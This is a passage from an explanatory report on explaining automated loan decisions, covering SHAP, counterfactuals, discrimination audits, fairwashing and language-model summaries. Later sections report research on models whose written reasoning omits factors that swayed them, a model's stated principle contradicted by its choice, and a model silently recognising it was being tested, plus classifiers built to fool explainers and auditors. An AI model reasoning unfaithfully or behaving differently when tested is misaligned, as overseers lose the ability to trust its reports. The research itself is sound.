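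*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews similar results for finding the closest counterfactual. The table combines them with the SHAP results, for features with a limited number of possible values. "Hard" means that no known method stays fast as the model grows.

| Classifier | Exact SHAP, independent features | Closest counterfactual |
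|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Efficient | Efficient |
| Logistic regression | Hard for the probability, efficient for the weighted sum | Efficient |
| Many trees added together | Efficient for the combined output | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |
| List of alternative rules, any of which is enough for approval | Hard | Efficient for a refused applicant |

Models made of many trees are popular for tabular data, but they pose a problem for lenders. SHAP scores are easy to compute for these models, while counterfactuals, which are closer to what the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, are hard to compute. For the rule-based models in the last row of the table, SHAP scores are hard to compute and counterfactuals are easy. To find the closest counterfactual, the bank only has to go through its rules and count the conditions that the applicant fails in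 each.

Artelt and colleagues also prove that approximation can be hard. They consider the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which penalises both missing the desired result and changing the application. Assuming P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a result within even an enormous factor of the best one for neural networks with one hidden layer, models that add up the outputs of decision trees, or models that copy the most similar past cases. The proof covers yes-or-no features and worst cases, so it doesn't show that the problem is this hard for a typical loan model.

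Most programs use heuristics, methods that often work well but don't guarantee that the change they find is the smallest that would have been enough. The bank can still check any counterfactual by running the classifier once on the altered application. It can therefore truthfully tell A that a change would have worked, but perhaps not that it was the smallest one.

Counterfactuals that change only one or two features are much easier to compute. With 200 features that have ten possible values each, there are 1,800 ways to change one feature and about 1.6 million ways to change two. A bank with a fast classifier could try them all. Trying every combination of three changes would take nearly a billion runs of the classifier, but advice that long may be of little use to an applicant.

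#### Approximate SHAP scores

Arenas and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can estimate SHAP scores for lists of alternative rules to within a chosen percentage of their true value, or even reliably tell which of two features has the higher score. This is true even when the rules contain only favourable conditions, such as "clean history AND guarantor".

As with database tuples, a program can still use sampling to estimate a SHAP score to within a fixed distance, such as 0.02. That is enough to separate −0.235 from −0.01, but it may not be enough to rank −0.235 and −0.21 correctly, and halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Sampling also makes it harder to distinguish a feature with a small effect from one with none. A bank that uses it should report close scores as ties and avoid giving a feature as a reason when its score is within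 the margin of error of zero.

### What to record

An applicant may ask for an explanation months after a refusal, and a court may want to check it even later. By then the bank may have retrained the classifier and replaced the reference data. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report with their scores, including the model, the features, the reference data, the method's settings and its known weaknesses. In their one-paragraph example for a credit model, they specify 14 features, 1,000 reference records from the training data and an exact calculation, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

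A bank that has to justify an individual letter needs somewhat more:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The version of the model that made the decision, and which output the bank explained | A retrained model may have different reasons, and a probability gets different scores from a weighted sum |
| The applicant's data exactly as the model received them | Steps such as grouping ages into bands can change the scores |
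| The explanation method and software version | Methods rank features differently |
| The reference population, and how the program handled correlated features | Both change what the scores mean |
| The number of samples, the random seed and the results of repeated runs | The seed lets others repeat the calculation, and the repeated runs show how stable it is |
| For counterfactuals, the distance measure, the features held fixed and the alternatives found | These determine which change the applicant saw |
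| How the bank turned the output into the reasons in its letter | The letter may report only 4 of 200 scores |

The reference population is the hardest item to keep, because it usually consists of other people's records and the GDPR limits how long a bank may store personal data. A summary of a few typical people would be easier to keep, but the bank would have to use it for the original explanation too, because switching to it later could change the scores. If the bank kept only A's scores, nobody could check whether −0.21 for payment history was correct, because the same rule gives −0.083 with a different population.

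## Explanations as evidence of discrimination

Some rejected applicants want an explanation because they suspect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as ethnicity, sex or religion. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with such a trait at a particular disadvantage, without a good enough justification.

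In either case, someone has to show that the trait, or a proxy for it, affected the outcome. EU equality law requires a claimant to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side then has to disprove it. A refused applicant rarely has such facts, because the bank holds the classifier and the other applicants' results. In the United States, evidence about how a lender decides became more important in July 2026, when Regulation B stopped allowing claims based on unequal results alone.

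If ethnicity has a large SHAP score and the program handled correlated features in the usual interventional way, the classifier used ethnicity. But the bank can't conclude from a score of zero that ethnicity played no part.

### Why a zero score proves little

Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from an ethnic majority and 100 from a minority. The bank's classifier uses only postcodes. It approves everyone from the north of the city and refuses everyone from the south.

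| Group | Live in the north (approved) | Live in the south (refused) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Minority | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The classifier does not use ethnicity as an input, so interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a score of 0 for all 200 people. A refused applicant's postcode scores −0.5, which accounts for the entire drop from the average approval rate of 50% to zero. The bank can truthfully report that ethnicity scored zero, even though minority applicants are only a quarter as likely as other applicants to get a loan.

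Postcode is a proxy here, a feature that carries information about a protected trait. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting the trait from the data does not make a classifier fair, because proxies for the trait remain.

The conditional version of SHAP, which uses only combinations of features that real people have, does better in this case. If we list ethnicity among the features, a refused minority applicant gets −0.15 for ethnicity and −0.35 for postcode. But even this version can miss a connection with ethnicity. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, adapted here to lending. A bank calculates points without using ethnicity. Half of one group get +1 point and half get −1, while half of the other group get +2 and half get −2. Both groups average 0, so both versions of SHAP give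 ethnicity a score of 0. If the bank approves everyone with more than 1.5 points, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

Using a proxy is not always illegal. Incomes also differ between groups, but a lender can usually justify asking about income because it affects whether people can repay. Using a postcode is harder to justify. The scores can help identify which feature the classifier relied on, but a court still has to decide whether the lender was entitled to use it.

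### The equal treatment test

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the scores of all the other features instead. If a classifier treats two groups alike, they argue, a person's explanation scores should not reveal which group that person belongs to. Their test has three steps:

1. Train the classifier on a third of the data, or take an existing one.
2. Calculate SHAP scores for the people in the second third, leaving out the protected trait. Train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those scores.
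3. Measure how well the inspector predicts the groups of the people in the last third.

The measure in step 3 is the AUC, the probability that the inspector correctly tells which person belongs to which group when we pick one at random from each, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If the scores contain no information about the group, no inspector can do better than guessing, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 is evidence of unequal treatment as the test defines it. In the postcode example, the inspector would reach an AUC of 0.80.

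#### How it differs from comparing approval rates

Comparing approval rates takes only the results into account. Two groups with the same pattern of SHAP scores must also have the same pattern of results, because a person's scores add up to their result minus the average. But groups with the same pattern of results can have different patterns of scores. Suppose a bank adds up points for salary and savings. Every man scores +1 for salary and −1 for savings, and every woman scores −1 for salary and +1 for savings. Everyone's total is 0, so comparing results shows no difference between men and women, but an inspector can identify everyone's sex from the separate scores.

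Mougan and colleagues first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records in which they controlled how strongly one feature correlated with membership in the protected group. When the classifier relied on that feature, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the classifier ignored the feature, the AUC stayed at about 0.5. An inspector trained on the raw data gave a false alarm in the second case, because it detected a difference between the groups that the classifier did not use.

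They then used US census data to train classifiers for four prediction tasks and compared racial groups in pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| What the classifier predicts | Groups compared | AUC from SHAP scores | AUC from predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Asian and other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Income above $50,000 | White and Black | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Being employed | Other and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |
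| Commute of over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |

In the last three rows, the predictions hardly distinguish the groups, but the scores behind them do. When Mougan and colleagues assigned people to groups at random in the income data, the AUC fell to 0.50, as expected. They also examined which scores the inspector relied on. In the income data, education was a strong proxy for race, and hours worked mattered less.

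#### What a high AUC means

The test shows less than the term "equal treatment" suggests. The bank in the salary and savings example gave everyone points by the same rule, and the scores differed only because men and women had different salaries and savings. Any lender that uses income will fail the test if incomes differ between the groups. A high AUC therefore shows that the classifier relies on features that separate the groups, but not whether the lender can justify using them. The test is better for finding proxies to investigate than for proving direct discrimination.

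The result also depends on the inspector. On the income data, a decision tree inspector reached AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.66 for five types of classifier, while a logistic regression inspector reached 0.77 to 0.82. Mougan and colleagues recommend using whichever inspector gets the highest AUC, but a bank testing itself has a reason to choose the one with the lowest.

### Explanations designed to mislead

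Everything so far depends on the scores describing the classifier accurately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a classifier that discriminates against real people but looks fair in the explanations from both methods. This is possible because LIME and SHAP rely partly on the classifier's outputs for artificial applicants, many of them unlike any real person, and the classifier can treat those applicants differently from real ones. The paper demonstrated this on several real datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants in Florida.

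A company may be able to hide discrimination from an explanation without changing its classifier. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the classifier fixed and changed only how the data represented age and race. For one person, grouping ages into bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth most important. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Analysts often group data in these ways for innocent reasons, so it is hard to prove that a company did so to hide discrimination. Patel's age bands had a milder effect on rankings, so the effect varies a good deal between cases.

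#### Misleading surrogates

A company could also mislead an auditor by explaining its classifier with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how a company could search for a surrogate that is fairer than the classifier it actually uses.

The bank with the postcode rule could explain its decisions with an income rule that matches 180 of the 200. Suppose the other 20 people are minority applicants whom the bank refused and the income rule would approve. The income rule would then approve 40% of minority applicants instead of 20%, shrinking the gap between the groups from 60 percentage points to 40. The bank can describe its explanation as 90% accurate even though it understates the gap by a third.

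Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such surrogates also work for people who were not in the data used to build them, and that a surrogate built for one classifier can even make another look fair. Both findings make detection harder. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk by how fair or unfair an accurate surrogate could look. In the postcode example, a set of rules that matches 90% of the bank's decisions could show a gap of 40 to 80 points, so an auditor should give little weight to a set that shows 40.

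#### When the explainer has something to lose

An explanation can be manipulated without including false statements. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al.) contrasts a developer who explains a model to find its faults with a bank that explains a refusal to an applicant. The developer wants the explanation to be right, but the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to challenge.

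The bank can choose among many explanations, because methods, settings and reference populations all affect the result. In a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. They also trained one classifier that diagnosed breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can look plausible even when the classifier has learned nothing useful.

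Finally, they argue that an examiner can check whether an explanation matches the classifier only by submitting cases and seeing the decisions. But an examiner who can do that can test the classifier for discrimination directly, and so no longer needs the bank's explanation.

This argument is convincing for discrimination, which usually shows up as a pattern across many people. It is less convincing for Applicant A, who can't submit test cases but might still spot a mistake in the bank's letter, whatever the bank's motives. The argument also doesn't rule out explanation methods for examiners. Bordt and colleagues accept that direct tests may resemble these methods, provided the examiner designs and runs the tests. An equal treatment test run by a regulator would meet that condition.

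### Defences and their limits

Scores built from sufficient reasons are harder to manipulate, because they depend on which feature values guarantee the classifier's output rather than on a sample of its outputs. Biradar and colleagues tested this on manipulated classifiers that decided almost every real case by race or gender alone.

| Data and protected trait | Method under attack | Trait ranked first by that method | Trait ranked first by scores from sufficient reasons |
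|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | LIME | 0% of cases | At least 84% |
| COMPAS, race | SHAP | 42% | At least 86% |
| German credit, gender | LIME or SHAP | 0% | At least 87% |

These are large improvements, though the Responsibility index often ranked other features joint first with race. The main drawback of these methods is that they normally require access to the classifier's internal structure, which a company with something to hide will be reluctant to share.

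According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, researchers have proved that a company can mislead auditors who see all its predictions if they rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model. Detecting the deception is also NP-hard under certain assumptions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) says that designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation is an open problem.

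### What auditors need beyond explanations

Auditors must at least be able to submit cases to the classifier, according to work on auditing cited in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025). They also need to choose the cases, because a gap in approval rates depends on the sample, and a company that supplies the sample can influence the result.

They also need statistics that suit small groups. Under a common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a group's approval rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of another group's. Suppose a bank approves half of a large group and three of the ten applicants in a small one. The small group's rate is only 60% of the large group's, but if its true approval rate were also one half, three or fewer approvals would occur by chance about one time in six. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and show when there are too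 few people to draw a conclusion. Another test in the same thesis checks whether the protected trait still affects people's ranking after accounting for legitimate features. Someone has to decide which features are legitimate, and if the auditor accepts postcode, the test will miss the discrimination in the earlier example.

Even a well-designed audit covers only the classifier that the company shows. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could change after passing. Suppose the bank shows an auditor a classifier that approves 50 of the 100 majority applicants and 50 of the 100 minority applicants. Once certified, it could use a different classifier that approves everyone in the majority and refuses everyone in the minority, which means changing 100 decisions. It can't change decisions that the auditor has recorded, because the auditor would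 notice. The gap it can still create is at least:

(N − B) / s

N is the number of decisions the company would want to change, B is the number the auditor records, and s is the size of the larger group. If the auditor records 40 decisions, the possible gap is (100 − 40)/100, or 60 percentage points, even if the bank wanted to change all 40.

The formula assumes that a company can change any decision without affecting the others. Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps in experiments with ordinary classifiers, which are less flexible, and larger audits reduced the gaps further but did not eliminate them. An auditor who could also examine the bank's stored decisions months later would have a good chance of noticing the switch, which is another reason to require banks to keep those records.

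### Article 4a and the use of sensitive data

Nearly all of these checks require knowing which group people belong to. The GDPR prohibits organisations from using data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. A bank may therefore have no lawful way to find out whether its classifier disadvantages an ethnic minority. The prohibition does not cover data on sex or age.

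The European Union addressed this problem in the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, such as a bank that bought its credit classifier, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It is already in force, so providers can check for bias before their high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

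Using the data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. For the newly included organisations, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six further conditions apply to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
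- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions protect applicants' privacy but make independent checks harder. Read literally, the fourth prevents a bank from passing the data to an outside auditor, so only the bank can run the test, and it has the least incentive to find discrimination. The fifth means the data may be gone by the time a refused applicant sues or the bank changes its classifier. Article 4a also doesn't oblige applicants to state their ethnicity, so a bank may be allowed to use the data but not have it. Nor does the article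 require deployers and the other newly included organisations to look for bias.

Equality bodies and other public authorities that enforce fundamental rights can instead use the amended Article 77 to obtain documentation about an AI system through the authority that supervises it. If the documents are not enough, they can ask that authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system, a power that predates the amendment. The tests could, for example, use pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode, with census figures showing the ethnic makeup of each area. This would not require data on any applicant's ethnicity, but the invented applications would have to resemble real ones closely, since a manipulated classifier may avoid discriminating only when the applicants look artificial.

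## Explaining decisions made with language models

Classifiers and database queries work on a fixed list of inputs, such as three features or a few rows of a table. A language model can instead read a whole loan file, including letters and bank statements, and write an assessment in prose.

Suppose Applicant A's bank now uses a language model to summarise loan files. A's 40-page file contains an application form, payslips, bank statements, a credit report and some emails. The model writes a half-page summary, which calls A's income unstable and mentions a missed payment and the lack of a guarantor. A clerk reads the summary but not the file, and refuses the loan. The summary leaves out an email in which the bank admits that the payment was late because of its own mistake.

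Nobody chose the features in advance, so there is no obvious set of items to score. Running the model again on the same file could also produce a different summary. But unlike a scorecard, the model can generate an explanation of itself on request.

### What the bank has to explain

The legal duties are the same as for a classifier. The European authorities' guidelines expect a human reviewer to look at all the relevant data, and this clerk saw half a page, which weakens any claim by the bank that a human made the decision. A court could find that the clerk "draws strongly" on the summary, as lenders did on SCHUFA's scores. The case for that finding is stronger if the summary ends with "high risk" than if it only lists facts. For most consumer loans, whether a human made the decision hardly matters, because the Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation whenever a credit assessment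 involves automated processing.

The bank might argue that summarising is only a preparatory task, which the AI Act exempts from its high-risk rules. But that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a summary that assesses A's finances probably counts as profiling. If Article 86 applies, the bank has to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision.

The letter can explain the model's role in one sentence, by saying that a language model summarised the file and the clerk decided from the summary. This may be the most useful sentence in the letter, because it tells A that the clerk may never have seen the email. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. The clerk can note at the time why the summary led to a refusal, but someone also has to explain why the model produced that summary from the file.

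### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model why it called A's income unstable. If the bank asks a month later, the model normally has no record of how it produced the summary, so it generates a plausible reason from the file and the summary. Asking when the model writes the summary avoids this, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its answer may change the answer. A bank should therefore ask for an explanation with every file or with none, since otherwise it could treat some applicants differently.

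#### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bank could store that text. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning omits factors that affect the decision. They had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. For each factor, a program wrote two versions of an application, one with the factor made prominent and one with it removed. The researchers looked for factors that significantly shifted the approval rate but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

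| Factor | Models affected | Rise in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.2 and 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

In one pair of applications, a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the applicant's debts were too high in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other, although the figures were identical. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion changed its decision.

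The result for tone is worrying for A, whose emails to the bank may be informal. If their tone made the model describe A's debts more harshly, neither the clerk nor A could tell from the summary.

These effects are small, and some rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended factor. The experiment also looked only for factors that the models' written reasoning left out. For QwQ-32B, the researchers set aside 97% of the candidate factors in the loan task because its reasoning cited them. Written reasoning can therefore cite most of the relevant factors and still omit one that matters legally. A model's stated principles are no more reliable. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that language models' choices in immigration decisions slightly favoured women, even though their output stated that gender should not influence such decisions.

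#### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
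2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Five other models predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers calculate what share of the prediction errors the explanation removed.

An explanation that raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. None of the seven datasets covered loan approvals.

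Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (GPT-5 and Gemma 3, for example, are families). The self-explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. An outside model could therefore supply about nine tenths of the benefit without access to how the first model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues treat the remaining advantage as evidence of self-knowledge, which seems fair. But a bank has to explain the procedure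 "actually applied", and any sensible reader would have guessed most of what these explanations convey.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. A factor that shifts the approval rate by three percentage points changes few individual decisions, so an explanation that omits it can still predict most of them.

Newer models may not leave a fuller record of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

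Training might improve self-explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes adding a piece of information to a prompt and rewarding the model for mentioning it if, and only if, it changed the decision. This would discourage invented reasons, but no single fact changed A's refusal under the bank's old three-feature rule, so a model trained this way could learn to mention none of the facts in cases like A's.

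A self-explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its decision, but it can suggest what to check. If the explanation is that a gap in A's wages made the income look unstable, the bank can remove the gap from the file and run the model again.

### Masking parts of the prompt

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, turn this kind of check into a systematic search. The prompt is the text that the model receives, which here means A's file and the bank's instructions. For A, the search would work like this:

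1. Choose a property of the output, such as "calls the income unstable", and a second program that can detect it.
2. Run the original prompt several times, usually ten, and count how often the property appears. Suppose it appears nine times.
3. Choose a threshold, such as five out of ten.
4. Replace one page with underscores, run the model ten more times, and count again. Repeat this for every page.
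5. If masking a page brings the count below the threshold, report that page as an explanation.
6. Try combinations of the remaining pages, starting with the smallest, until there are enough explanations or the time runs out.

Suppose the count drops from nine to one when the bank masks the March statement, which shows no wages. The bank can then tell A where the phrase "unstable income" came from, and A can reply that March was spent on parental leave.

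#### What the experiments found

Goethals and colleagues tried the method on two small models, masking words or sentences. In one experiment, they had the models continue news headlines and measured how often the continuations leaned to the political right. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, each model's continuations leaned right in eight of ten runs. Masking "RFK" reduced this to three for one model, and masking "Trump" reduced it to zero for the other.

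The words the method identified as influential also affected one model's continuations of new headlines. The continuations leaned right 49.8% of the time for headlines chosen because they contained the 20 most influential words, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the figure to 31.4%. These results are good evidence that the method finds real influences on average.

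Individual explanations are less certain. For the second model, masking the word "to" in the same headline reduced the count from eight to one. Goethals and colleagues call their explanations correct, but with only ten runs, some could be due to chance. If the model calls A's income unstable 60% of the time whichever page is masked, ten runs with one page masked will still give a count below five about one time in six, so six or seven of the 40 pages would look like explanations. With 100 runs for each page, the expected number of false explanations falls below one.

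#### How well it fits the legal duties

This method comes closest to the Court of Justice's suggestion of telling people how a variation in their data would have changed the result, but hiding a page is different from changing its contents. A summary might describe A's income as uncertain because a payslip is missing, so masking a payslip could make the result worse for A even if its contents had counted against A. To learn how a wage in March would have changed the result, the bank has to add one and run the model again.

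The search also doesn't extend past the summary to the clerk's decision. The bank can run the model 400 times, but a clerk asked to decide 400 times would remember the earlier versions. The bank could use a program that imitates the clerk, but it would then be explaining the program's decisions instead of the clerk's.

A method that looks for what influenced the output also can't find information that should have influenced it but didn't. The summary left out the email about the bank's mistake, so masking that email changes nothing and the search would treat it as irrelevant, even though it is the page A most needs the clerk to see.

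### Scoring passages and records

Goethals and colleagues note that the units could also be whole documents, database records or personal data. The problem then resembles explaining a query answer, where the inputs are tuples, and the same scores apply. Suppose both the March statement and the payslips show the gap in A's wages. Masking only one leaves the summary unchanged, but masking both removes the word "unstable". A bank that masked one document at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Responsibility gives each a score of 1/2, as it did for Petra's two jobs.

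The main obstacle is cost, because each test requires new summaries. The table assumes that a summary costs five cents.

| Method | Summaries needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask each of 40 pages, 10 runs each | 400 | $20 |
| Mask each of 40 pages, 100 runs each | 4,000 | $200 |
| Mask every pair of pages, 100 runs each | 78,000 | $3,900 |
| Estimate each page's Shapley value to within 0.05 | About 121,000 | About $6,000 |
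| Test every combination of five documents, 100 runs each | 3,200 | $160 |

The number of runs given for Shapley values comes from a cautious statistical bound, so fewer would often be enough. Even so, grouping the pages into five documents takes far fewer runs and still reveals overlaps like the one between the statement and the payslips. A bank could run this analysis for an applicant who asks for an explanation, though probably not for everyone it refuses.

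Some systems search a database and pass only selected records to the model. A log of those records is then the easiest evidence to get. If the email isn't in the log, the model never received it, and the search caused the omission. If it is, the model received the email but left it out of the summary. To prevent another omission, the bank needs to know which happened, and it can't learn that from a score for the summary's wording.

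A bank can also have the model cite a page for each statement in the summary. This helps with oversight because the clerk can check each statement quickly. But a citation is another self-explanation, so it doesn't prove that the model based the statement on that page.

### Reading internal activity as text

While a language model processes a file, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In principle, this could let researchers explain what the model did without relying on the explanation the model itself generates.

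*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn a language model's activations, which are numbers, into sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but the team found that they became more informative as training progressed.

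Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers supported that finding with other methods. The method is valuable to a trained investigator who has time to confirm each lead.

The tool is harder to use in a letter to A. Its descriptions can reveal details about a person that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. If a description mentioned A's gender, the bank would know that the model had probably picked up this information, but not whether it affected the summary. To find out, the bank would have to change the clues to A's gender and run the model again. A long file also produces a huge number of activations, so someone would have to choose which descriptions to report. And a bank that uses a model over the internet usually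 can't see its activations, though the team has released versions of the tool for popular open models.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) proposes comparing a model's self-explanation with its internal activity. A mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the explanation, but the comparison requires access to that activity.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey said that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while methods for turning activations into text are improving. Anthropic already uses them in some of its monitoring of deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from full reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for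 Interpretability* (2025). A bank therefore can't expect a complete description of the model's workings soon, but the Court of Justice doesn't require one.

### What to send the applicant

The summary that led to the refusal is already in plain language, which gives the bank an advantage over one that uses a complicated classifier. The summary is also personal data about A, so A can probably get a copy under Article 15 of the GDPR. The bank should send it without waiting for a request, because A is more likely to notice the missing email than any of these methods are to reveal it.

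The letter could say that a language model summarised the file and that the clerk refused the loan because of the unstable income and the missed payment. It could add that the model's description of the income depended on the lack of wages in March, if the bank has confirmed this by changing the statement and rerunning the model. It should tell A how to correct the summary and how to have someone read the original pages. If the clerk's note gives only the missed payment as the reason, the letter shouldn't cite the income too to make the refusal look stronger.

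To write such a letter truthfully, the bank needs a record that runs from the source data through retrieval and recommendation to the decision and its effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this decision–action lineage. The record has to include the model version and A's data, which a bank should keep for any classifier, as well as the instructions, any log of selected records, the clerk's note, and whether the clerk opened the file. Above all, the bank has to keep the exact summary the clerk read, because running the model again might produce one that mentions the email.
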